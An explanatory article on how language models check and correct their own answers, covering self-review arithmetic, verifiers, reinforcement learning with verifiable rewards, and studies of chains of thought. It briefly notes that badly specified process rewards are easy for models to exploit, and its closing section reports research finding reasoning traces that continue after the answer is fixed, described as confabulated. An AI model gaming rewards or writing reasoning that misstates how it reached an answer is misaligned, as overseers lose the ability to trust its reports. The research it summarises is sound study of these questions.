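# How AI models check their answers before giving them: self-review, verifier-guided search and training with verification

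## What does it mean for a model to check its answer before giving it?

A language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, is trained on a very large body of writing to continue a text. Language models make mistakes, and a system can catch some of them before the user sees anything by judging a first answer and replacing it if it seems wrong. Self-verification is a model's judgement of whether its own answer is correct. Self-correction is a model's replacement of its own wrong answer with a right one, without outside help. A model can succeed at self-verification but fail at self-correction, because it may recognise that an answer is wrong without being able to find a better one.

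In the Game of 24, for example, the player must make 24 from four given whole numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number exactly once. For 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. A tempting wrong answer is 4 × 8 − 8, which equals 24 but leaves out the 7.

### Writing one token at a time

Models read and write text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. For each new token the model makes a single pass of computation over its context, meaning the question plus whatever it has written so far. Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, writes the end of that pass as

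$$p(w_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$$

where $x_{\le t}$ is the context, $h_t$ is the list of numbers that the pass computes from it, and $W$ is a table of weights fixed in training. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Nothing in this loop deletes a token, and nothing in it tests whether the answer as a whole is right.

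Once the model has written "4 × 8 − 8", then, it reads those tokens every time it chooses another. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, concluded that such models "have no mechanism to correct their own errors" and that a solution which goes off course soon becomes unrecoverable. The arithmetic of long tasks makes this expensive. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and never repairs an error. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the number of steps at which its chance of a flawless run falls to $s$:

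$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, its chance of making no errors falls to one half after about 69 steps. At 99.9 percent accuracy, that happens after about 693 steps.

The formula treats errors as independent, but the same researchers found that they are not. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of common words, then at every turn supplied one more word and asked for the running total. They also rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong. The larger that share, the worse the models did at turn 100, and this happened in larger models too. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) had already reported something similar in prose answers. It collected questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and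 then made false claims to defend it. In a separate query, ChatGPT identified 67 percent of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87 percent.

A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its final answer, lets the model revise. It can write an answer, an objection to it and a second answer before it starts its reply. The mistake and the objection both stay in the context, and later tokens depend on both. Writing out steps helps even without revision. A model that Cobbe and colleagues trained solved 20.6 percent of school word problems when it wrote out its working and 5.2 percent when it gave the answer directly.

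Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's developer documentation says the chain of thought can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which the user does not see. The company's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that switch the reasoning off. Its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, write the chain of thought to an "analysis" channel and the reply to a "final" one, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

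The evidence is mixed on whether this room frees a model from its earlier mistakes. In the running-total experiment, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on kept their accuracy even when every earlier total was wrong. But in *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 11 reasoning models one or two wrong drafts and told them to verify each draft before solving the problem, and accuracy typically dropped by 10 to 20 percent. On hard instances of the Game of 24, one wrong draft lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 78 to 42 percent. The expressions the models wrote after seeing a draft were also closer to it in structure than those they wrote without one. Labeling the draft as wrong did not eliminate the problem. The strongest models lost little accuracy, and on one set of competition problems Gemini 3 Pro lost none with a single wrong draft.

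The conflict may arise because the Qwen3 models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier totals, whereas Cheng and colleagues told their models to study the drafts. An earlier mistake probably does less harm when the model solves the problem from scratch.

### Three places for a check

The first place a model can check its answer is inside a single chain of thought. Asked to make 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8, a reasoning model might write 4 × 8 − 8 = 24. This is its first candidate answer, meaning the first complete answer to appear in the chain, before any later checking. It might then list the numbers it has used, write that the 7 is missing, try 8 ÷ 8 = 1 and 7 − 1 = 6, and arrive at 6 × 4. The user receives only the last expression. The same run of the model produces and checks the answer, so the check has all the earlier reasoning in its context, including whatever led to the mistake.

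A separate review pass starts from a finished draft. The system puts the puzzle and the draft "4 × 8 − 8" into a new request and asks for errors. If the review reports the missing 7, another request asks for a corrected version. The reviewer can be the same model, a different model or an ordinary program such as a calculator. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes self-feedback, where one model both writes and reviews, from external feedback. A review request can leave out the reasoning behind the draft and present the draft as someone else's work. This may matter because *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most of the models it tested failed to correct errors in their own output that they did correct in text from outside.

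The third arrangement uses many candidates. A generator, the model that produces candidate answers, attempts the puzzle several times with some randomness in its choice of tokens. Suppose it returns these four:

- 8 + 8 + 7 + 4, which makes 27
- 4 × 8 − 8, which makes 24 without the 7
- 4 × 7 − 8 ÷ 8, which makes 27
- (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4, which makes 24

In best-of-N sampling, a model generates several candidate answers, a verifier scores each one, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The verifier is a program or model that judges whether an answer is correct. This method only chooses among the candidates, so it fails if all of them are wrong. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each problem and found that choosing among them with a verifier raised performance about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

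These arrangements can be nested. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the reasoning model o1, reports the model's results on a mathematics competition for American high-school students. o1 produced a chain of thought in each attempt, and it solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt at each. Taking a majority vote over 64 attempts raised this to 83 percent, and using a learned scorer to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 percent. The move from voting to the scorer also increased the number of attempts, so the gain can't all be attributed to the scorer.

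### Kinds of verifier, and their errors

An outcome verifier judges a finished answer. For the puzzle, it only needs to compute the value of the expression and count the numbers. A process verifier judges partial work, usually step by step. Researchers also call it a process reward model when it is a trained model. If a solution begins with 4 + 8 = 12, the remaining numbers are 7, 8 and 12, which can't be combined to make 24. A good process verifier would give that step a low score before the generator continues. Starting with 8 ÷ 8 = 1 leaves 1, 4 and 7, which can still make 24, so that step should get a high score.

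A verifier can accept a wrong answer (false acceptance) or reject a correct one (false rejection). For example, a verifier that computes the value but doesn't count the numbers used will accept 4 × 8 − 8. A verifier that compares text with the answer key "(7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4" will reject "4 × (7 − 8 ÷ 8)", even though it is correct. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (Venktesh, Rathee and Anand, 2025) gives another example of false rejection, in which a rule fails to match "2 hours" with "120 minutes".

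Learned verifiers can pick up such errors from their training data. Cobbe and colleagues labelled each sampled solution by its final answer alone, so solutions that reached the right number through faulty reasoning went into the training set as correct.

### Checking in use and checking in training

All of the checks so far happen while the model is in use. They use computation on every question and don't change the model's weights. Developers can also check answers during training and use the results to update the weights, which affects every later answer.

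One way to train a model with verification is to filter its answers. The model writes many answers, a verifier (possibly the same model) judges them, and the developers train the model further on those that passed. Another way is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. When an automatic check of the answer supplies the reward, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines one reward for outcomes and another for process.

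The outcome reward is 1 when the verifier finds the final answer correct and 0 otherwise. It is cheap, but it gives no hint of which step went wrong. The process reward adds up a score for each of the $T$ steps in the solution:

$$R_{\text{process}} = r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_T$$

Each score $r_t$ depends on the question and on the working up to and including step $t$. These scores are harder to collect than a judgment of the final answer, and easier for the model to exploit if the developers specify them badly.

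After training, the verifier need not be present at all. A model can answer alone, with whatever habits of checking the rewards have strengthened.

### When checking is easier than producing

Checking can help most when a system is better at judging answers than at producing them. The size of this advantage is called the generation-verification gap. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the gap as positive when choosing among $n$ candidates yields the right answer more often than a single attempt does.

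Finding a number's factors takes much more work than checking them. To find two factors of 8,633 by hand, one can divide by the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), and the first to go in evenly is 89, on the twenty-fourth try. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Solutions to the Game of 24 are also easier to check than to find, as are solutions to sudoku, an example from Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei also lists tasks where checking isn't easier. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it.

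A model has little to check its answer against when the question is about an obscure fact. In an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 was asked for a date three times and told to reply only if it knew. It gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all wrong. To judge whether 15-06 is right, the model would need to remember the date, and it guessed because it didn't. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested self-checking on trivia questions by using models' own judgement to filter their answers. Accuracy rose by less than one percentage point, or fell, at every model size.

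*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) qualifies this. It trained models on invented facts and found that they could recognise a fact before they could recall it. The gap can be large for facts that a model has seen occasionally in training. When asked for the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time, but when given scores to judge, it accepted 80 percent of correct ones and rejected 88 percent of wrong ones. Both abilities fail if a model has seen a fact too rarely, and the gap closes once it has seen the fact often. These findings may differ from the trivia result partly because Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores, while the trivia models had to judge their own guesses, which they had necessarily already found likely.

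A model may be unable to check answers reliably even when the task is easy to check in principle. Song and colleagues found that the largest Qwen-2 model solved about 9 percent of small sudoku puzzles, and that keeping only the solutions it approved raised the figure to about 26 percent. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing, apparently because checking a grid also takes some reasoning.

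The evidence is more encouraging for hard mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the steps of their own solutions to open-ended problems. On nearly every problem, they judged a larger share of the steps accurately than they had written correctly. Approving every step would make the two shares equal, so the difference between them is the number of wrong steps caught minus the number of correct steps rejected, as a fraction of all steps.

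### Chronology

- **2021:** Cobbe and colleagues train verifiers to rank sampled solutions to school word problems.
- **2023:** Self-Refine prompts one model to write, criticise and revise its own drafts.
- **2024:** OpenAI announces o1, which learns by reinforcement learning to correct mistakes in a hidden chain of thought.
- **2025:** The Chinese company DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with rewards from automatic checks.
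- **2025 and 2026:** Developers build systems that check whole proofs, some of them with formal proof checkers such as Lean, software that mechanically checks every step of a proof written in its language.

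## Does asking a model to review its answer improve it?

A review pass needs no training and no second model, only a few more requests. Self-Refine, a method from 2023, is the best-known version. A single model writes, criticises and revises:

1. The system sends the model the task, and the model writes a first draft.
2. The system sends back the task and the draft, and asks what is wrong with the draft and how to improve it.
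3. The system sends the task, the draft and this feedback, and asks for a new draft.
4. The new draft goes back to step 2. The loop ends after a set number of rounds, or when the feedback finds nothing left to fix.

Self-Refine's developers reported that the loop beat direct answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by 5 to 40 percentage points, depending on the task.

Self-review adds no outside information, because the same weights produce both the draft and the feedback. The model might also misclassify a correct draft as wrong and replace it with an incorrect one.

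### The arithmetic of review

Let $p$ be the accuracy of first drafts, $a$ the chance that review fixes a wrong answer, and $b$ the chance that it spoils a right one. Accuracy after review is

$$p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

The first term is the share of answers that were right and stayed right, and the second is the share that review corrected. Review therefore helps only when $(1-p)a$ exceeds $pb$.

If 80 of 100 answers are right ($p = 0.8$), and review fixes a wrong answer with probability $a = 0.2$ and spoils a right one with probability $b = 0.05$, then on average it fixes 4 answers and spoils 4, so accuracy stays at 80 percent. Review is four times as likely to fix a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one, but there are four times as many right answers. With the same $a$ and $b$ but $p = 0.5$, review fixes 10 answers and spoils 2.5 on average, which raises accuracy by 7.5 percentage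 points.

The condition can also be written as $p < a/(a+b)$, which gives the starting accuracy above which review does harm. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes it as a requirement that $a$ be more than $p/(1-p)$ times as large as $b$. That multiplier is 3 when first drafts are 75 percent accurate and 19 when they are 95 percent accurate, so review has to become much safer to break even as models improve. At 95 percent, a reviewer that spoils more than one right answer in 19 lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

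Both rates depend on how the reviewer judges answers and how it rewrites them. To fix a wrong answer, the reviewer must reject it and then find a right one, so false acceptance lowers $a$. False rejection raises $b$ because the reviewer may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### How answer keys flattered the early results

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested self-review on models of that time. They asked each model to answer a question, review its answer, and then answer again based on the review, for up to two rounds of review. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school word problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions.

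| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Review with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, word problems | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, word problems | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The last column follows the procedure of some earlier papers that had reported large gains. The system compared each answer with the answer key and asked for a revision only if the answer was wrong. This makes $b$ zero, so accuracy can't fall. It also rewards guessing, because the common-sense questions have only five options each. A model that chose wrongly and then picked at random among the untried options would find the right answer within two rounds half the time. Guessing alone would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8 to about 88 percent.

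When GPT-3.5 reviewed its answers without the answer key, its accuracy on the common-sense questions fell by half. Huang and colleagues suggest that this happened because the wrong options often sound relevant and a request for review pushes the model to choose a different option. They also tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and all three lowered accuracy.

These totals are not enough to calculate $a$ and $b$. GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 word problems correctly before review and 183 after one round. Reitich points out that GPT-4 could have fixed anywhere from none to all nine of its wrong answers and spoiled anywhere from 8 to 17 right ones. When the procedure used the answer key to protect right answers, the count rose to 195, so GPT-4 must have fixed exactly four wrong ones.

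Self-Refine's results had a different flaw. One of its tasks was to write text that used every word on a long list, but only the feedback prompt made this requirement clear. When Huang and colleagues reran the task, self-review raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. After they put the full requirement in the opening prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and self-review lowered the score to 75.1.

Review also requires extra requests to the model, which a system could use for fresh attempts instead. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's solutions to the word problems over two rounds. This took nine responses per problem and got 83.0 percent of the problems right, while a majority vote over nine independent responses got 88.2 percent right.

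### Fix and spoil rates in newer models

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) measured both rates in 29 models with downloadable weights. The tests were yes-or-no questions about a passage, school word problems, and questions about whether one thing causes another. Each model answered, then received the question, its answer and an instruction to reconsider. Review lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the yes-or-no questions, 10 of 28 on the word problems and 9 of 26 on the causal questions.

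Two Llama models show how much starting accuracy matters. On the word problems, Llama-3.1-8B fixed 35 percent of its wrong answers but made 19 percent of its right ones wrong. On the yes-or-no questions, Llama-3.1-70B also fixed 35 percent of its wrong answers and made only 5 percent of its right ones wrong. Yet the small model gained 25.5 points and the large one lost 1.1, because the small model started at 17 percent accuracy and the large one at 89 percent. By the formula above, the small model's rates would have lowered accuracy from any starting point above about 65 percent.

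Some models trained on long chains of thought did well. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B corrected 48 percent of its wrong answers to the word problems and changed 4 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy by 6.5 points. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which started above 92 percent, corrected 27 answers and made 31 right ones wrong. A token limit had cut off about half of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's first chains of thought, so its result might differ with a higher limit.

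The wording of the request changes how often models fix wrong answers and how often they spoil right ones. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions to reconsider the same yes-or-no answers. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral instruction lowered it least. More forceful instructions to switch added more spoiled answers than fixed ones. This is expected because switching a yes-or-no answer always corrects a wrong answer or spoils a right one, so if most first answers are right, a general push to switch does more harm than good.

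A system can also review only some answers. Zhang trained classifiers to predict whether review would help, using features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. On the yes-or-no questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8 percent with no review, 72.3 percent when it reviewed every answer and 86.0 percent when it reviewed only those the classifier selected. But on the causal questions, the classifier for Qwen3-Coder-30B left accuracy at 56 percent, while reviewing every answer would have raised it to 84 percent. Zhang calls the classifier results exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that every classifier was tested on questions that had not been used to tune it.

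### Does a model overlook errors because they are its own?

Low fix rates could mean that a model lacks the knowledge to spot its mistakes, or that it has the knowledge and doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* separates these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. In one example, the question is 1 + 1 and the error is "The answer is 3." The model replied that the answer was 2 when the error was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when the error was in its own reply.

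The benchmark defines the blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

A blind spot of 100 percent means that the model never recovers from an error in its own reply, though it sometimes does when the same error is in the user's message. The average across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. On word problems with planted errors, the models reached the right answer 18 percent of the time when the error was in their own reply, 80 percent when "Wait" followed it, and 88 percent when the error was in the user's message.

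"Wait" may be less useful in practice than these figures suggest. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the results give evidence about $a$ but not $b$. A model that reads "Wait" after a correct answer might abandon that answer.

Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the ones a model makes. The benchmark's author took errors that three small models had made and failed to correct, and showed them to the same models in the user's message. The models corrected only 4 to 11 percent of them, depending on the model and the test. They had the knowledge to correct those, but may have lacked it for the rest. For small models, then, where an error appears seems to explain only a small part of their failure to correct themselves.

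The blind spot is also smaller in some stronger models. It averaged 41.4 percent in Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and was close to zero or negative in reasoning models. This is probably because ordinary training examples contain almost no corrections, while the examples that reasoning models produce for training other models contain many.

If a model overlooks errors in its own text, moving the text to a new session should help it find them. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, the only model in these review experiments that was released in 2026. Opus wrote 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Song planted five errors in each and had Opus review them under four conditions. Song scored the reviews using F1, which combines the share of planted errors that Opus found with the share of its complaints that matched a planted error.

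| Review | What the reviewer could see | F1 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| New session | Only the finished piece | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 27.1 |
| New session with the request | The piece and the original request | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 21.7 |

A review in a new session clearly beat a second review in the same session, but its lead over a single review in the same session was small enough to be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a significant lead over the single review too, but Song withdrew that result after excluding a run whose records could not be confirmed as the model's own output. The comparison is also imperfect because the reviewer wrote in Korean in the old session and English in the new one.

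Song's results don't necessarily conflict with the blind spot. The models in *Self-Correction Bench* were continuing a reply without being asked to check it, while every reviewer in Song's experiment was asked to check. An explicit request may already have some of the same effect as "Wait". Even so, Opus found only about 27 percent of the planted errors in the best condition. The experiment measured only detection, so we don't know how many errors Opus would have fixed.

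### Reviewing with a different model

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models judge their own answers, answers from other models in the same family (such as Llama 3 or Qwen3), and answers from models in other families. The study covered 37 models on nine tests, from sudoku to social science. The judge could only accept or reject each answer.

The researchers measured what they call verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the accuracy of the model that wrote them. A system would approach this improvement if it kept asking for new attempts until the judge accepted one. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and the judge accepts 54 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Then 54 of the 74 accepted answers are right, or 73 percent, a gain of 13 points. If the judge instead accepts 36 of the 40 wrong answers,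 it accepts right and wrong answers at the same 90 percent rate, so the accepted answers are still only 60 percent right and the gain is zero.

Checking helped least when models judged their own answers and most when they judged answers from other model families. A judge accepted wrong answers more often the more closely its own solutions resembled those of the model it was judging. Lu and colleagues compare this to people's tendency to favour reasoning like their own. The result supports using different models to write and check answers, as some systems for mathematical proof do.

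The reasoning models in the study gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, which may be because they had already checked them while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73 percent of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Once a model has fixed the mistakes it can easily find, a second review by the same model is unlikely to find the rest. The largest model in the study had 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the results may not apply to the leading commercial models.

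### Making the same mistake again

Telling a model that its draft is wrong doesn't ensure that its next draft will be better. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

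In half the sessions the models had to invent four questions, and in the other half they had to find four existing trick questions that were not already on the test. Three other model calls graded each question for validity, novelty and clarity. When a question failed, the model explained the failure, wrote advice to itself, and tried again with that advice in the prompt.

The share of valid questions rose from 23 to 44 percent. It could not have fallen, because the system sent back only the failed questions, so $b$ was zero, as in the early experiments with answer keys. When a retry also failed, it failed in the same way 85 percent of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 75 percent because a few kinds of failure were so common. The grading was also noisy, and the graders agreed only moderately with human judges.

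Retries succeeded much more often when the models had to find existing questions than when they had to invent them. Of the invented questions, 17 percent passed at first, and the final totals imply that about 13 percent of the failures passed on a retry. Starting over would probably have worked as well. Of the existing questions the models found, 29 percent passed at first and about 44 percent of the failures passed on a retry, perhaps because the models knew which questions to avoid. Weatherhead and colleagues also tried asking for replacements without any reflection, which worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice.

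*RefineBench* (2025) suggests that models have difficulty finding what needs to change in their answers. It uses checklists to grade answers to 1,000 problems in 11 fields. Most models improved little over five rounds of revision without feedback, but improved a great deal when told what was missing. Without feedback, reasoning models kept returning to the aspects they had addressed at the start.

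Stronger models may also make mistakes that are harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), which used older models, GPT-3.5 corrected 68 percent of its errors over three rounds, while a stronger DeepSeek model corrected 20 percent in the first round and then stopped improving. Calculation errors made up 62 percent of GPT-3.5's mistakes but only 22 percent of the DeepSeek model's. The rest were errors such as setting up the problem wrongly, which a model can't fix by redoing the calculation. If this pattern holds more widely, better models gain less from review both because $p$ is higher and because $a$ is lower.

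### What tools add

Feedback from a tool can improve both rates because it gives the model new information. In *CRITIC* (2023), the model writes a draft, tests it with an outside tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and uses the tool's output to write a critique. If the model concludes that the draft is correct, it stops. Otherwise it revises the draft and tests it again.

Suppose the draft is a computer program and the tool runs it on a set of tests. If the program passes, the system leaves it alone, so $b$ falls to nearly zero as long as the tests are correct. If it fails, the report can show which input caused the failure and what the program returned. The model no longer has to detect the error and has a clue to its location, so $a$ rises. With $p = 0.8$ as before, but $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0$, accuracy goes from 80 to 88 percent. Incomplete tests lower $a$ because some wrong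 programs pass, and incorrect tests raise $b$ because they send good programs back for repair.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey, concluded that self-correction works when reliable outside feedback is available or when the model has had large-scale training in self-correction.

Some faults remain hard to fix even with a test report. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) had models revise solutions to programming puzzles after seeing the type of error and the number of tests passed. The models fixed syntax errors and crashes most often. Wrong logic and slow algorithms were much harder to fix, probably because a slow program may need a different method rather than a small edit. The study counted a revision as a fix if it passed more tests than the previous version, so these results overstate how often models fully corrected a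 program.

Unreliable outside input can also do harm. Reitich gave one model's worked solutions to another model, which then solved the same 500 arithmetic problems. Solutions from Llama 3.2, the stronger model at this task, raised Mistral's accuracy from 35 to 85 percent. Mistral's solutions lowered Llama's accuracy from 84 to 67 percent, fixing 32 wrong answers but spoiling 114 correct ones. Reitich found a similar effect in code. A revising model broke 28 of 357 programs that already passed their tests when it worked from the program alone, and 100 when it also received material written by another model.

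## Do the second thoughts in a reasoning model's working change its answer?

Reasoning models review their work without being asked. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model had to find the side length of the equal-sided octagon left by cutting the corners off a 10-inch square. The model found that each side is 10√2 − 10 inches, or about 4.14. It then wrote "Wait", recalculated the expression to more decimal places, and got 4.14 again.

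The second calculation didn't change the answer. The answer may already have been right, or the model's final answer may not depend on passages like this one. Counting how often answers change can't distinguish between these possibilities, so researchers have also altered the working and recorded whether the answer changed.

### How often a later answer replaces the first

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked every line that gave a candidate answer, and people checked a sample of the marks and accepted 94 percent. The researchers then compared each candidate with the one before it. In more than 90 percent of cases, the later candidate repeated a right answer or the same wrong one. The share of cases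 in which a right answer replaced a wrong one was mostly below 2 percent. The text after the first candidate answer took up 17 to 48 percent of all tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2 percent figure understates how well checking works, because it includes cases where the answer was already right. A fairer measure is the chance that the next candidate is right when the current one is wrong. For two small models that Kang and colleagues trained, this was 4 to 6 percent. A chain can contain several later candidates, so its overall chance of correcting a wrong answer is higher. That chance still seems low compared with the separate review passes that Zhang measured, in which some models fixed 35 to 48 percent of their wrong answers, though Zhang's problems were easier.

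Models can also check their work before they reach a first complete answer. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, used GPT-5 to classify every step in chains from four reasoning models. Often a third or more of the steps commented on the model's own reasoning, and in Qwen3-8B about half of those were checks of an earlier result. Between 85 and 95 percent of the checks confirmed it. The remaining 5 to 15 percent is several times the share of corrections that Kang and colleagues found after the first answer. The two studies used different methods, but the difference suggests that checks lead to more corrections before the first answer than after it. The first answer may therefore already have benefited from several checks.

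### Changes of strategy

A model can also drop its approach partway through its reasoning and try another. These switches became known as "aha moments" after DeepSeek's developers highlighted examples from their models. To test whether the switches help, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They collected over a million chains of thought on mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a grid to free one of them. GPT-4o judged whether each chain switched strategy.

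About 6 percent of the chains of reasoning contained a switch, where the model changed course partway through. In the smallest model, chains with a switch were right 2.6 percent of the time and chains without one 16.4 percent. But five in six of the switches came from Rush Hour puzzles, and the model solved almost none of those whether it switched or not. On mathematics alone, it was right 14 percent of the time with a switch and 33 percent without. Comparing attempts at the same problem reduced this gap to 8 points. Much of the gap therefore arose because hard problems provoke more switches. The remaining 8 points may have a similar cause, since a model is probably more likely to change course when an attempt is already going badly. On crossword clues, chains with a switch were right more often, though that difference could be due to chance.

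The results for larger models are hard to use because the paper reports DeepSeek-R1's switching rate as below 0.3 percent in one place and 5 percent in another.

Reconsideration worked better when the researchers prompted it. After each first attempt, they queried the model again with an added line that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32 to 41 percent. The second pass fixed 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones, 23 percent of each group. Accuracy rose because most of the first answers were wrong. By the break-even formula for review, $p < a/(a+b)$, these rates would lower the accuracy of any model that is right more than about half the time.

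A system therefore needs some way to tell which answers are likely to be wrong. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $v$. Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability, and high when many tokens are plausible. The second pass brought larger gains on the 20% of attempts with the highest average entropy. The switches that models made unprompted didn't reliably help, even on those attempts.

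### Altering a step and watching the answer

Zhao and colleagues tested whether individual steps affect the answer. They took a finished chain of thought, changed the numbers in one sentence by 1, 2 or 3, and cut the chain off after that sentence. They then added "The final result is", so that the model had to answer at once. They ran the test with the earlier steps intact and again with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too. A step's score is the average change in the model's confidence in its original answer:

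$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y \mid C, s) - P(y \mid C, s')\big| + \big|P(y \mid C', s) - P(y \mid C', s')\big|\Big)$$

Here $y$ is the answer the model gave after its full chain, $s$ is the step, $s'$ is its altered version, and $C$ and $C'$ are the intact and altered earlier steps. A score near zero means the model was almost equally confident whichever version of the step it read. The researchers call steps with very low scores decorative.

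On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60 percent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. The share was about 35 percent for Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were calculations, but some were checks, including the second calculation of the octagon's side.

A check can get a low score and still be useful. When the earlier working is intact and correct, a model should keep its answer even if a later check contains a wrong number. The half of the test with altered earlier steps is more informative, because there a correct check could fix the answer. But the test makes the model answer immediately after the check, when it might normally write another paragraph to resolve a contradiction between the check and its earlier steps.

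Deleting steps in bulk gives stronger evidence. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy. Its accuracy fell quickly when they removed high-scoring steps instead. The model therefore didn't need many of the steps to reach the answer from a finished chain. Those steps may still have been useful while the model was writing the chain, because it generated every later step with them in its context.

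Another experiment used only cases in which the model had followed altered earlier steps, ignored a correct check and answered wrongly. The researchers shifted the model's internal activity on the check towards the pattern typical of high-scoring steps. At best, the model then got about 51 percent of these cases right, so at least some ignored checks contained usable information. But because the model had originally got every case wrong, accuracy could only rise. The experiment didn't measure how often models ignore correct checks, or how many right answers the same intervention would make wrong.

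### Whether the answer is fixed before the checking starts

A check can't do much if the model's answer is already fixed when the check begins. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to find when the answer becomes fixed. After each reasoning step, they passed the model's internal state through the weights that normally produce next-token probabilities, and read off the probability of the correct answer. They counted the model as committed when this exceeded 30 percent, and checked whether the written reasoning had stated the answer yet. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the two agreed on 62 percent of steps. The researchers classed 58 percent of the mismatches as "confabulated", meaning that the model kept writing after its answer had stabilised.

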